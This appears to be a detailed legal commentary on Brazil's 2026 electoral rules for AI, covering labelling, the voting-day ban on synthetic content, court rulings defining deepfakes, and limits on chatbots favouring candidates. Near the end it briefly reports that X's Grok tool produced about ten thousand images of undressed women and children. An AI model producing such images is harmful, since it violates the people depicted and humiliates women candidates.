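Meta's *Inteligência Artificial*, a guide to the company's rules for the 2026 election, explains how labelling works on Facebook and Instagram. The advertiser first selects the special category for social issues, elections or politics, then marks which media in the ad were digitally created or altered. Meta adds an "AI information" label near the notice that identifies the ad as paid or electoral, and records the declaration in its Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements. Meta rejects ads that it decides break its labelling rules, and repeated failures can bring further sanctions.

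Meta's procedure covers only photorealistic images, video and audio, but article 9-B has no such limit. An advertiser boosting an AI-drawn cartoon could therefore follow Meta's instructions, declare nothing and still break the electoral rule by leaving the cartoon unlabelled. Meta's "AI information" label also omits required details, because it does not tell voters which technology the campaign used or whether the scene is fabricated.

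In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, an analysis written for three digital-rights and research groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcome the new field as a gain in transparency. They argue that disclosure helps voters judge whether online advertising is true and where it comes from. The claim about origin is more convincing than the claim about truth, because AI-made content, such as a video or a chart of unemployment, can be accurate or false.

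The declaration field depends on advertisers' honesty, so it will not catch anyone who wants to deceive. It is more useful as a record, because a campaign that left the box empty will find it harder to tell a judge later that it made an innocent mistake, and researchers can count the declarations. But unpaid posts don't go through this form, and they made up most of the content that worried the court in 2026. For those posts, Meta relies partly on software that detects signs of AI and labels them automatically.

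### How many posts carried a label

Lupa's count of the official campaign gives the best available figure. It includes 1,423 AI-made posts, of which about 770 (54%) had no label and about 650 were labelled.

The overall labelling rate mixes campaigns' compliance with voluntary disclosure by users and, possibly, automatic labels from platforms, so it doesn't mean that campaigns ignored the rule more than half the time. By late September, official campaign accounts had published just under a quarter of the AI-made posts. If that share held until the run-off, they published about 350 of the 1,423. Even if all of those were labelled, some 300 labelled posts must have come from other accounts, whose owners often had no duty to label anything. To measure compliance, researchers would need the rate for official accounts alone, excluding exempt edits. News coverage of Lupa's first eleven days of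 monitoring did report that some candidates had used AI without identifying it.

The method could also have made the 54% figure too high or too low. Researchers can recognise a labelled post as AI-made at a glance, but they need detection software for an unlabelled one, and such software often fails. They therefore probably miss more unlabelled posts than labelled ones. But a team looking for suspicious material will tend to collect posts whose makers concealed the use of AI.

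Even with full compliance, labels would show voters only how a video was made, not whether its claims are true. Labels could also make unlabelled posts seem more trustworthy than they are, particularly to viewers who assume that the rule works, though Brazilian voters had little reason to assume this in 2026.

### What the ban around voting day covers

From 72 hours before the end of the election until 24 hours after it, Article 9-B, § 3-A forbids anyone to publish, republish or boost new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or "public person". The ban applies even if the content is labelled and otherwise lawful. Resolution 23.755 does not define "new" or "public person".

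"New" could refer to when content was made or when it was first published. The difference matters if a campaign finishes a video on Tuesday and saves it for Saturday. The date of publication is the better test because the rapporteur's stated aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises, and a video held back until Saturday would be one. Law 9.504 uses the word in the same way. It makes publishing new content online on polling day a crime but lets material already online remain. A guide to the 2024 election from São Paulo's regional court, TRE-SP, gives the penalty as six months to a year of detention, with community service as an alternative.

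On this reading, it is legal to share an AI video on Saturday if it was first posted on Wednesday, and the ban on republication applies only to content that first appeared after the period began. A campaign could therefore get around the rule by posting thirty videos on an obscure account on Wednesday and spreading whichever ones it needs over the weekend. A judge could refuse to count a post that almost nobody saw as publication, but the resolution sets no threshold for how many people must have seen it.

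"Public person" certainly includes ministers, former presidents and famous entertainers. It probably includes television journalists. Deepfakes during the campaign often showed them announcing false news. Influencers with a local following and private citizens who have just gone viral are harder to classify.

The term clearly excludes fictitious people. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok e põem em xeque* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 24 August that videos of AI-generated "voters" declaring their choice for president had 7.4 million views on TikTok. A new video like these could appear on the Friday before the vote without breaching § 3-A, as long as it did not use a real politician's face, voice or words. The permanent deepfake ban, which covers fictitious people, might still apply.

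There is also doubt about whether the ban covers content that uses a person's image without altering it, such as an authentic photograph of a candidate on an AI-drawn background. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral banned content that "uses" a person's image, voice or statements, but the rapporteur, Nunes Marques, described it in his vote as content that "modifies" them. The enacted text should prevail, so the ban applies to the photograph, although a defence lawyer could reasonably cite his vote to argue otherwise.

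The exemptions create a similar problem because they release quality improvements and composite photographs from the labelling duty but do not mention the ban. Read literally, § 3-A could therefore stop a campaign from using AI to clean up the sound of a real speech given on Friday and posting it that evening. That would be absurd, because the rule is meant to prevent surprises. Judges can avoid this result by not counting exempt edits as synthetic content.

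Other differences in wording make the ban broader than the labelling duty. The ban refers to synthetic content without the word "multimedia", and it protects a person's statements as well as their image and voice, so it may cover a written quotation that AI has invented for a candidate. It also omits the words "in election advertising", but a news site may probably still reproduce a new fake during the ban in order to expose it. The ban is a paragraph of article 9-B, which opens with election advertising, and in Brazilian legal drafting a paragraph normally supplements the opening of its article. An express exception for journalism would have been safer.

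In its official guide to the 2026 campaign, TRE-SP (2026) described the period around voting day as a total block on AI, without mentioning that the ban is limited to candidates and public persons. A campaign that followed this advice would have stayed within the law but given up lawful uses of AI, such as a new AI-drawn map showing voters how to reach a polling place.

### When the ban started and ended

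The polls were due to close at 17:00 Brasília time on both Sundays. Counted from then, the ban ran for 96 hours, from 17:00 on Thursday to 17:00 on Monday. O Popular (2026) also counted the 72 hours back from the end of voting.

In *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, Yuge (2026) instead counted the 72 hours back from the opening of the polls at 08:00 on Sunday, so the ban would start at 08:00 on Thursday and last 105 hours. The TSE's official electoral calendar (2026) lists the ban as beginning on Thursday 1 October and Thursday 22 October, without giving an hour. If the ban covered all of each Thursday, it started at midnight and lasted 113 hours.

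| | First round (4 October) | Run-off (25 October) |
|---|---|---|
| AI ban, counted from the scheduled close of polls | Thursday 1 October, 17:00, to Monday 5 October, 17:00 | Thursday 22 October, 17:00, to Monday 26 October, 17:00 |
| AI ban, start date in the TSE's calendar | 1 October, no hour given | 22 October, no hour given |
| Last day of paid boosting | 1 October | 22 October |
| End of the stop on boosting | 5 October, 17:00 | 26 October |

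The wording of § 3-A favours a 17:00 start, because both periods depend on the end of the election. On that reading, a labelled AI video published at noon on Thursday would have complied with the resolution but not with the calendar. A cautious campaign would still have stopped at midnight on Wednesday, because the court that wrote the calendar also judges the disputes.

The STF's last-minute decision to extend voting in the run-off by two hours also made it unclear when the ban applied. If the election ended at 19:00, the ban continued until 19:00 on Monday. Read literally, the rule also moved the start of the ban from 17:00 to 19:00 on Thursday, so a post published at 18:00 that day would have become retroactively legal three days later. The sensible solution is to set the start by the scheduled closing time, but the rule does not provide for this, probably because nobody expected voting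 hours to change.

### The separate stop on paid boosting

Article 29, § 11 of the same resolution bans all paid or boosted election advertising online around voting day, whether or not it involves AI. The TSE first approved such a ban on 20 October 2022, on a proposal by Alexandre de Moraes. Brasil de Fato reported at the time that it would run from 48 hours before voting day until 24 hours after. The 48 hours are counted back from the start of Sunday, so Thursday is the last day a campaign can boost anything. The platform must switch off any remaining ads itself, even if the campaign paid for a longer run.

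The two restrictions overlap from Friday to Monday, when nobody may boost a campaign post of any kind. The AI ban also covers unpaid posts, and it starts earlier, on Thursday. That evening, a campaign could still pay to promote an ordinary video of its candidate, but not a new AI-made one.

### The case for the ban

A fake released shortly before voting may mislead voters before anyone can correct it. Boselli and colleagues suppose that the TSE had in mind the 2025 Buenos Aires city election. Hours before voting, an AI-made video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that Silvia Lospennato, a candidate from his own party, had withdrawn, and urging people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni. Lospennato was still running, and Macri had made no such statement. Macri was not a candidate, which may explain why the Brazilian rule protects public figures as well as candidates.

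Courts can order platforms to remove a video. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), platforms normally have up to two hours to comply, and less on the eve of the vote and on voting day. But that period begins only after someone has noticed the video, a lawyer has filed a complaint and a judge has ordered its removal. Meanwhile, people can download the video and share it in private groups.

The electoral calendar makes it even harder to reply. In the first round, free airtime on radio and television, rallies and paid boosting ended on Thursday, and the last debates could run only into the early hours of Friday. A candidate attacked by a fake on Friday night could still hand out leaflets, speak to reporters and post without paying, but had no quick way to reach a mass audience. This applies a little less to the run-off, when free airtime and debates continued until Friday.

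A complete ban is also easier to apply than a ban on falsehoods. The judge only has to decide whether the content is new, AI-made and uses a protected person, and does not have to find out whether a politician really said something. Proving that AI was involved can be difficult, but a campaign that labels its video as AI-made has admitted it. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques defended preventive measures of this kind in June 2026.

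### Objections to the ban

Boselli and colleagues point out that the four-day ban in § 3-A may add little. Deepfakes are illegal throughout the campaign, and that prohibition, read literally, already covered the AI videos that § 3-A bans. The court's September ruling weakened this objection. It limited the deepfake ban to realistic content, which excludes cartoons and other stylised videos, so § 3-A now prohibits some videos that the deepfake ban leaves out. § 3-A also covers still images, which the deepfake ban does not.

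But a ban that covers more also restricts more lawful speech, because most of what it adds is content the TSE otherwise allows, such as a labelled cartoon mocking a candidate's tax plan. A small campaign that cannot afford a film crew may depend on AI for its videos, and a candidate may want an AI voice to translate a speech into an Indigenous language. The ban also affects the television programmes on the last Thursday evening, because they aired after 17:00.

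The restriction is brief and leaves other forms of speech open, as supporters can point out. The tax cartoon can appear on Wednesday, and the candidate can still record a video on a phone on Friday. That is enough for material a campaign can plan, but the rule also bans an honest AI-made reply to an event on Friday, when political news matters most. A ban limited to realistic content would have preserved most of the protection while restricting less speech, though judges would then have had to decide what counts as realistic during the busiest weekend of the year.

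The opposite complaint is that the ban does too little, because content published before it starts keeps circulating. Someone planting a fake has an incentive to publish it on Wednesday night, and voters may still be watching it on Sunday. Section 3-A covers publishing, republishing and boosting, but not a platform's ordinary recommendation systems, which can show Wednesday's video to new viewers throughout the weekend.

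Under the ban, the victim of a fake posted on Wednesday still has about three days to respond, whereas the victim in Buenos Aires had hours. A court can also order an illegal deepfake removed no matter when it was posted. The attacker still gains something, but less than they would without the rule.

Many effective falsehoods involve no AI. On 13 October, iG's *TSE manda retirar post falso sobre uso de droga em ato pró-Lula* (2026) reported that a justice had ordered the removal of posts about drug use at a rally for Lula on São Paulo's Avenida Paulista. The posts used a video from another occasion. Even on the eve of the vote, § 3-A would not have applied to them, because misdating a real video takes no AI. The court would have had to use its older rules against false content, with the delay that the AI ban is meant to avoid.

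### Enforcement during the two bans

The TSE relied on those older powers during the second ban. On the eve of the run-off, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de publicarem conteúdo falso até a eleição* (2026) reported that a justice had barred Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, two right-wing politicians with large online followings, from publishing false content until the election. The fine for disobedience was R$100,000. The justice cited earlier court decisions about the two men's posts to justify acting in advance.

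This order and § 3-A both try to prevent harm. The order covered false content from two people with a record of contested posts, however they made it, while § 3-A applies to everyone and depends on the technology used to make the content. The order is more precise against known offenders, but it cannot stop an anonymous account that first appears on the Saturday before the vote.

Lupa's totals give only a rough idea of whether people obeyed the ban. Its researchers confirmed 503 more AI-made posts between 29 September and 24 October, about 19 a day, compared with 21 a day earlier in the campaign. Roughly six of those 26 days fell under the ban, so if new AI posts had largely stopped on those days, the average should have fallen further. But the team had a backlog of nearly a thousand suspect items in late September, so some of the later confirmations were probably of older posts. Others may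 have shown no candidate or public figure. A count by date and hour of publication would be a much better test, especially if it compared the Wednesday before each vote with the Friday after the ban began.

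## What counts as a deepfake

Campaigns can lawfully use most AI content if they label it, but Article 9-C, § 1 of Resolution 23.610 has banned deepfakes since 2024, whether labelled or not. A politician who uses one risks losing the candidacy or the mandate. The TSE changed how it interpreted the term during 2026. In May it held unanimously that a synthetic video could be illegal without proof that it could mislead anyone. On 1 September, two weeks into the campaign, a divided court limited the term to content realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording.

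### The ban as written in 2024

The TSE's one-sentence ban covers synthetic content in audio, video or both, so a cloned voice in a voice message counts. It doesn't cover still photographs, however convincing, or invented written quotations. The content must be digitally generated or manipulated, so a human impersonator doesn't count. The ban doesn't mention AI, so it also covers recordings doctored with ordinary editing software.

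The content must create, replace or alter a person's image or voice. A video of a speech that never took place creates both. A face swap replaces an image, and changing a few words of a real speech alters a voice. An AI-drawn background does none of these things and needs only a label.

The person can be living, dead or fictitious. Including fictitious people makes more sense as protection for voters, who might believe an AI-generated nurse describing conditions in a local hospital, than as protection of reputation, since an invented person has none. But the definition also covers an AI-generated presenter who only reads out a manifesto. That is hard to reconcile with article 9-B, § 3, which lets campaigns use labelled avatars to communicate with voters as long as they don't simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person.

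The content must also serve to harm or favour a candidacy. This includes flattering videos as well as hostile ones, but not a scam that uses a fake celebrity to sell an investment. The ban applies even if the person has authorised the content, so candidates may not use clones of their own voices.

Under § 1, the content does not have to be false, harmful or realistic. The separate ban in the opening paragraph of article 9-C does include the first two conditions, since it covers fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. That ban is also limited to election advertising, and § 1 does not repeat the limit. Much of the argument in 2026 was about which of these conditions judges should read into § 1.

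### The overlap with permitted AI content

Before the campaign, the electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026) warned in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the labelling article and the deepfake ban use the same verbs. A campaign may use AI to create or replace images and sounds if it discloses this, but it may not create or replace a person's image or voice at all. Both articles can cover the same video, so each side in a lawsuit can cite the one that suits it.

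Coura and colleagues blame the overlap on a change in technology, arguing that the 2024 rules suited an older technique. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The programs they used needed an existing video to alter. Generative AI can produce a similar result from a written description alone, and viewers can no longer tell which method somebody used.

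Coura and colleagues give an example from the 2024 race for mayor of São Paulo. Tábata Amaral's campaign published a deepfake, then replaced it with a version that used a kind of image manipulation the rules did not ban. The lawsuit over it failed. They attribute the failure partly to the lawyers presenting the technology badly and the court analysing it badly.

In January 2026, a technical body of the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law approved a proposal to ban the reuse of identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, living or dead, even with permission. New content that imitates nobody in particular, such as an invented narrator, would be lawful if labelled. Falsehoods would be illegal whatever technology produced them. The TSE received the proposal for the February hearings but did not change the wording of § 1.

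The proposal would have improved the rules by removing the ban on fictitious people. But it makes a video's legality depend on how somebody made it, and Coura and colleagues themselves argue that people can no longer tell this from the video. If a model learned a politician's face in training, a person can generate a video by typing the politician's name, and under the draft article could claim to have reused no existing footage. The proposal is also unclear about whether candidates may use avatars of themselves. Its explanation seems to allow this because people own their own image, but the draft article forbids using existing material to simulate even the candidate.

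### The Fortaleza ruling

The TSE interpreted § 1 strictly in a case from the 2024 municipal elections. Evandro Leitão, the Workers' Party (PT) candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to endorse him. The first judge imposed a fine of R$15,000. The regional court of Ceará cancelled the fine because it thought the video could neither help nor harm a candidacy.

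Leitão's lawyers told the TSE that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing. They cited ADI 4451, an STF decision that protects satire and exaggeration, and argued that regional courts had come to require a deepfake to look plausible. That last claim has some support. The regional court of Maranhão, for instance, protected a satirical video containing a rudimentary deepfake because the video didn't ask people to vote against anyone, clearly offend anyone's honour or spread a known falsehood.

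In the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), which ended on 8 May, all seven justices voted to keep the fine. The rapporteur, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, wrote that the ban is "objective", meaning that a judge only has to decide whether somebody falsified digital content for electoral purposes and doesn't need proof that it could mislead voters. Cueva cited two decisions that individual colleagues made in 2025, including one in which André Mendonça upheld a fine over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

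### The convention video

At its convention on 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party (PL) made Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate and played an AI-made video that reproduced the face and voice of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. The former president was under humanitarian house arrest at the time, according to Correio Braziliense (2026).

TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) quotes the script. The simulated Bolsonaro complained of being "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision", said that no prison would silence the feeling of hope, and asked supporters to welcome Flávio "with open arms" as their candidate. He also said "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro President". Jornal de Brasília's *Bomba no TSE* (2026), a column published the next day, notes that the party's video carried a notice disclosing the use of AI.

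The Federação Brasil da Esperança, an alliance of the PT and two smaller parties, PCdoB and PV, asked the TSE to have the video taken down, arguing that it was both a deepfake and early election advertising. The PT also complained to the STF that the video evaded a restriction on Jair Bolsonaro that also covered acts through third parties. By 30 July, Alexandre de Moraes of the STF and the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had reached opposite views of the video (*Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*, Correio Braziliense, 2026).

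Some commentators began to speak of a "benign deepfake" (*deepfake do bem*). In *TSE cria regras para uso de IA nas eleições*, Maffi (2026) describes this as AI content that simulates a real person without attacking opponents, spreading falsehoods or manipulating voters' choices. Maffi also describes the resolution as restricting manipulated material that misleads voters or attacks rivals, but omits that the ban also covers content that favours a candidacy, even if the person shown has agreed to it. Under the 2024 wording, therefore, a deepfake couldn't be lawful merely because it was benign.

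A better defence was that the video was not advertising. Admar Gonzaga, a former TSE justice, made this argument in July, saying that the video was not meant to influence voters (Amorim, 2026, *Os argumentos de um ex-ministro do TSE que não vê ilegalidade*). Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers also argued that a message shown at a party convention was not early election advertising.

The justices tried to settle their differences before voting. Imirante's *TSE se reúne nesta quinta em busca de consenso sobre IA* (2026) announced a meeting for Thursday 13 August. The next day Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, reported that the justices still disagreed about how far the ban went and had doubts about the penalties. They met behind closed doors on 18 August, but on 26 August Lima (2026), in *TSE flutua entre divergências internas sobre o uso da IA nas campanhas*,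 reported that the court was still divided. By then the campaign had been running for ten days, and parties were publishing AI videos without knowing which definition the court would apply.

### The three holdings of 1 September

Nunes Marques, who was also the rapporteur, won on every point. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with him. The votes below are from Meio News, which does not name the dissenters on the last point. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) attributes the objection about streaming to the three justices who lost the main vote.

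| Question | The court's answer | Vote | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the court act against the video? | No. The court also defined a deepfake as content realistic enough to simulate a real recording. | 4–3 | Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, Estela Aranha |
| Does the ban apply outside election advertising? | No | 5–2 | Cueva, Azevedo Marques |
| Does streaming a convention online turn an endorsement into early advertising? | Not automatically. Judges must consider the content, language, audience and context. | 4–3 | Cueva, Azevedo Marques, Aranha |

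Under the new definition, a deepfake is highly realistic synthetic content, made or manipulated with AI or an equivalent technology, that creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or statements. The main change from the 2024 wording is the requirement that the content be highly realistic. The new definition also replaces "digitally" with the narrower "AI or an equivalent technology", so ordinary editing may no longer qualify. It adds a person's statements, where the 2024 wording mentioned only image and voice.

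The PL's video imitated Jair Bolsonaro's appearance and voice, but the request to act against it failed because the majority didn't consider it election advertising. The court therefore didn't need the realism requirement to decide the case. The justices used the case to give campaigns a general rule, which Terra reports was to apply from then on.

### How the majority reasoned

Nunes Marques first called the convention a closed event and held that support addressed to party members "is not necessarily to be confused with advertising directed at the electorate", according to Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*. Party conventions do have internal business, since members choose candidates there. But the PL streamed this one on YouTube, where anyone could watch it, so it probably wanted to reach more than its members.

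He answered that streaming an event does not by itself change what the event is. The resolution gives him some support, because article 3, § 6 has since 2024 allowed parties and would-be candidates to broadcast pre-campaign activities live on their own channels. That permission would be worthless if every stream turned a lawful activity into advertising. This does not mean that a party may stream anything it likes, and the court left room for judges to decide differently in another case.

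Nunes Marques also found no explicit request for votes, which is the weakest part of the argument. Words equivalent to an explicit request also count, and "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro President" comes close. In the hall, the line could mean that members should nominate him, but viewers at home had no part in the nomination, so for them it could only be about the election.

Five justices then accepted that the deepfake ban applies only to election advertising. One of them was Aranha, who voted against Flávio Bolsonaro on the result. This limit is a natural reading of article 9-C on its own, because § 1 is part of an article that opens with election advertising. It is hard to reconcile with article 3-C, which applies article 9-C to "political-electoral content" published outside the campaign period, with no mention of advertising.

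The majority could reply that article 3-C imports the ban along with its limits and so covers only early advertising. On that reading, article 3-C would add very little to the deepfake ban, because early advertising is already illegal, with or without AI. A party could also publish a realistic fake endorsement before the campaign as long as it didn't ask for votes, which is hard to reconcile with the article's purpose.

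Nunes Marques added that using AI at a convention did not in itself show an intention to get around electoral law. Intention may matter when a court sets a penalty, but § 1 does not make the ban depend on it.

### How the dissenters reasoned

Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Aranha agreed that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it stopped being lawful once the party broadcast it live on social media. Article 2, § 5, which the TSE added in March 2026, supports this argument. It requires advertising within a party to follow the statutory rules on internet advertising, where applicable, if it appears online. Those rules include the article that judges use to fine people for deepfakes. The amendment doesn't settle the case, because "where applicable" doesn't specify which rules apply, but it shows that the court had already stopped treating online party communication as purely internal.

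Cueva kept to the definition that the whole court had adopted in May, under which synthetic content that aims to help or harm a candidacy is a deepfake, however unrealistic it looks. Three members of the September majority (Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira) had joined the May ruling. The fourth, Toffoli, was not on the bench then, and Cármen Lúcia, who had joined the May ruling, had left by September. If Toffoli had sided with Cueva, the federation would have won 4–3.

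Azevedo Marques also thought the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly. He had explained why on 14 August, in a separate opinion in another case. In his view, a synthetic video is false because it shows someone saying something they never said, even if the message is flattering. He argued that voters should decide based on real events, so a court doesn't need to ask whether the video could deceive them.

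The harm is harder to see when a label tells viewers that the video is synthetic and the person shown agrees with every word. Azevedo Marques's opinion does not cover that situation in detail. Such a video can still mislead, because labels get lost when people trim and forward it, and later viewers see what looks like a real speech.

The strict reading is harder to defend when the content is obviously unreal. An animated cartoon in which a rival sings about raising taxes is synthetic video, alters the rival's image and aims to harm a candidacy. Cueva's definition would make it illegal even if no one could mistake it for a recording. This result is the best reason to require realism, especially since the STF has protected satire in elections.

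Aranha took a position between the two camps. She accepted that the ban covers only election advertising, but evidently thought the streamed endorsement was advertising. Two weeks before the ruling, she had publicly defended voters' right to authenticity (Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA*, 2026).

### The ruling applied to examples

The table assumes that a campaign publishes each item as election advertising after 16 August and outside the four-day ban around voting day.

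| Item | Is it a deepfake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Animated cartoon of a rival | No | It could not pass for a real recording. It still needs a label. |
| Convincing clone of a rival's voice | Yes | Audio is enough, and the ban covers real and invented words alike. |
| Stylised avatar of the candidate | No | Nunes Marques expressly excluded stylised avatars. |
| Lifelike avatar of a consenting candidate | Yes | Consent is not a defence. |
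| Real speech with the background noise removed | No | The ruling excludes improvements to sound and image quality. |
| Lifelike video of a dead politician endorsing a candidate | Probably | The definition still includes the dead, but see below. |
| Lifelike video with a prominent AI label | Probably | A label is a separate duty, but see below. |

The last two depend on what the court meant by realism. Meio News describes the test as whether the content can simulate a real recording, while Terra describes it as whether the content is apt to confuse voters. In most cases, both tests lead to the same result.

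A video of a famous politician who died decades ago can look real without confusing voters. Suppose a party publishes a lifelike video of Getúlio Vargas, the president who died in 1954, praising its candidate for 2026. Few voters would believe that Vargas had recorded it. If realism means the power to confuse, the video is lawful and the word "dead" in the definition has very little effect. It is therefore better to judge the footage by its appearance. This reading also fits better with the May ruling, in which the court refused to require proof that a video could mislead.

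The same choice decides whether a labelled video counts as a deepfake. If the test is the risk of confusion, a campaign could argue that its labelled video no longer meets it, because a clear on-screen notice reduces that risk. The notice makes no difference under a test based on appearance. The appearance test is safer for voters, since copies circulate without their labels, and it keeps the deepfake ban separate from the labelling duty. But a campaign lawyer could reasonably have argued for the confusion test, and nothing in the reported holdings rules it out.

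The convention video could also become illegal if reused. The court protected an endorsement made at a party event and streamed as part of it. If Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had cut out the video and posted it in September with a request for votes, the new audience and context would have made it election advertising, and it would have met every other part of the definition. The streaming exception is therefore fairly narrow in practice. Parties must hold their conventions between 20 July and 5 August, and once the campaign opens they can't rely as easily on the distinction between members and voters.

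Crude fakes are harder to classify. Leitão's celebrity video might fall outside the new definition if a judge accepted that the editing was as poor as the defence claimed. But a poorly edited video can still fool someone who watches a few seconds of it on a small screen, and the ruling does not specify whose judgement counts. A specialist, a typical voter and an elderly relative could disagree about the same video.

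### The August order on a football video

Just over two weeks before the convention ruling, the same seven justices had dealt with an AI video from the other side. On 13 June Lindbergh Farias, a PT federal deputy, posted a video on Instagram of an imaginary football match in which Lula's team won. The players included lifelike versions of Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption said Lula was thrashing the "famílicia", a blend of the Portuguese words for "family" and "militia", and accused the group of wanting to let organised crime take over the state. According to the PL's complaint, the video had 30,600 views, and Farias had about 727,000 followers.

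The PL asked the court to remove the post, stop Farias from publishing it again, block copies automatically and warn other platforms. The justices unanimously confirmed a provisional order by Mendonça that granted only part of this in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). Instagram had to remove the post within 24 hours, and Farias could not republish it without a clear AI label. Mendonça refused the wider blocking because it might also block legitimate criticism or news reports about the dispute.

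Mendonça accepted that satire and football metaphors are normal parts of political debate. He based the order on the combination of lifelike images, a negative electoral message and no visible label. The playful tone did not remove the risk, because people often watch short videos quickly and out of context.

The order and the September ruling agree about realism. Mendonça distinguished the football video from caricatures and obviously fictitious images, much as Nunes Marques later did in defining a deepfake. The decisions are harder to reconcile on what counts as advertising. Both videos appeared before the campaign and reached the public online. The lack of an explicit request for votes helped Flávio Bolsonaro, yet Mendonça treated the football video as early negative advertising without identifying an explicit request to vote against anyone. The different audiences explain part of this,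 since the PL could claim to be addressing its members, while Farias addressed the general public from the start.

Mendonça's order also treated the problem as one of labelling, and it left Farias free to publish the video again with a label. Azevedo Marques objected in his separate opinion. He agreed that the post should come down but thought it also broke the deepfake ban. Under the definition the court adopted in September, the video looks like a deepfake. It is synthetic, lifelike and about real people, and the court had already provisionally classified it as election advertising. If the video is a deepfake, a label would not be enough, and Farias would have been unwise to rely on the order's permission during the campaign.

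PT supporters could fairly object that the court had acted against Leitão and Farias but not against Flávio Bolsonaro. They were more likely to suspect bias because Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the STF. The votes only partly fit that suspicion, since Toffoli, whom Lula appointed to the STF in 2009, joined the majority in September, and the decisions against the two PT politicians were unanimous. The PL had also labelled its video, whereas Farias had not. Even so, the court would have been less open to the charge of choosing a definition to suit a candidate if it had defined deepfakes before the campaign.

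### What the ruling changed for other courts

The September definition brought the TSE closer to the regional courts that had protected crude or satirical videos. State judges who had followed the Fortaleza ruling since May now had to assess how realistic a video was. This test required more judgement than the old one, so judges were more likely to reach different results, and they had to decide cases within days.

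Article 9-F of the resolution obliges judges to follow the TSE's collective decisions on identical or substantially similar content, but only when the falsehood concerns the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. This excludes most deepfakes. A fake video about a candidate for governor, for example, usually concerns none of these subjects. If a regional court misapplies the definition, the losing side has to appeal, which can take far longer than a campaign. Leitão's case reached its final vote at the TSE more than eighteen months after the 2024 election, when he had already been mayor of Fortaleza for over a year.

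## What chatbots may say about candidates

The rules on labels and deepfakes mostly govern material that campaigns publish. When a voter asks a chatbot about the election, the answer is private, so rival campaigns cannot see it or reply. The TSE allows a campaign's own chatbot to ask for votes, but article 28, § 1-C, bars general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI from favouring anyone.

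### A campaign's own chatbot

Since 2024, article 9-B, § 3 has set the same two conditions for campaign chatbots as for avatars. Both must be labelled, and neither may simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. *Desmontando a Máquina* (Varon, Mastrascusa and Braga, 2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Coding Rights, explains that to meet the first condition, the campaign must tell people explicitly that they are not dealing with a human.

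A WhatsApp bot may introduce itself as the campaign's automated assistant and explain the candidate's housing plan. It breaks the rule if it writes "I grew up in this neighbourhood and I need your vote", because it is then simulating a conversation with the candidate. Labelthe bot or not, this is unlawful, since the ban on simulation is a separate condition. The ban also applies to unrealistic simulations. The September ruling excluded stylised avatars from the definition of a deepfake, but a cartoon of the candidate that chats in the first person still simulates a conversation, as does a text-only bot that writes as the candidate.

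The ban is harder to apply when a candidate records fifty genuine answers and has software choose the one that best fits each question. It probably still applies, because it concerns the exchange, which is simulated even though the candidate's words are real.

### What general assistants may not do

Article 28, § 1-C applies to application providers that offer AI systems "or equivalent technology". In the text approved by the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, these companies may not:

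- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties;
- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including through automated replies;
- create or alter photographs, videos or other recordings that contain sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate;
- produce election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

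All four bans apply even if the user asks for the content. The companies can't rely on the resolution's exemption for private messages, because it covers only messages from a natural person.

Read literally, the ban on indirect favouring would stop ChatGPT from drafting a candidate's speech, because a good speech favours the candidate who gives it. It could also make campaign bots impossible, since many run on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, and that model would be recommending a candidate whenever the bot promoted its candidate. But article 9-B assumes that campaigns use AI for both purposes. The two rules are compatible if § 1-C covers only what an assistant presents as its own answer, and not material that users request and then publish as theirs, but the resolution does not make this distinction.

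§ 1-C also does not require chatbots to be accurate. Boselli and colleagues welcomed it partly because chatbots invent facts about candidates and repeat errors from other sources, including other AI systems. But giving the wrong date for the run-off, for example, does not obviously favour anyone, so the rule covers only part of the problem that worried them.

### Sexual images and attacks on women candidates

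The ban on sexual images followed a scandal in early 2026 over Grok, the social network X's AI tool. According to Boselli and colleagues, Grok produced about ten thousand images of undressed women and children. They argue that removing such images and punishing those involved is not enough, because by then the victim has already been harmed. Varon and colleagues describe fake nudes as a systematic way to humiliate and silence women who run for office.

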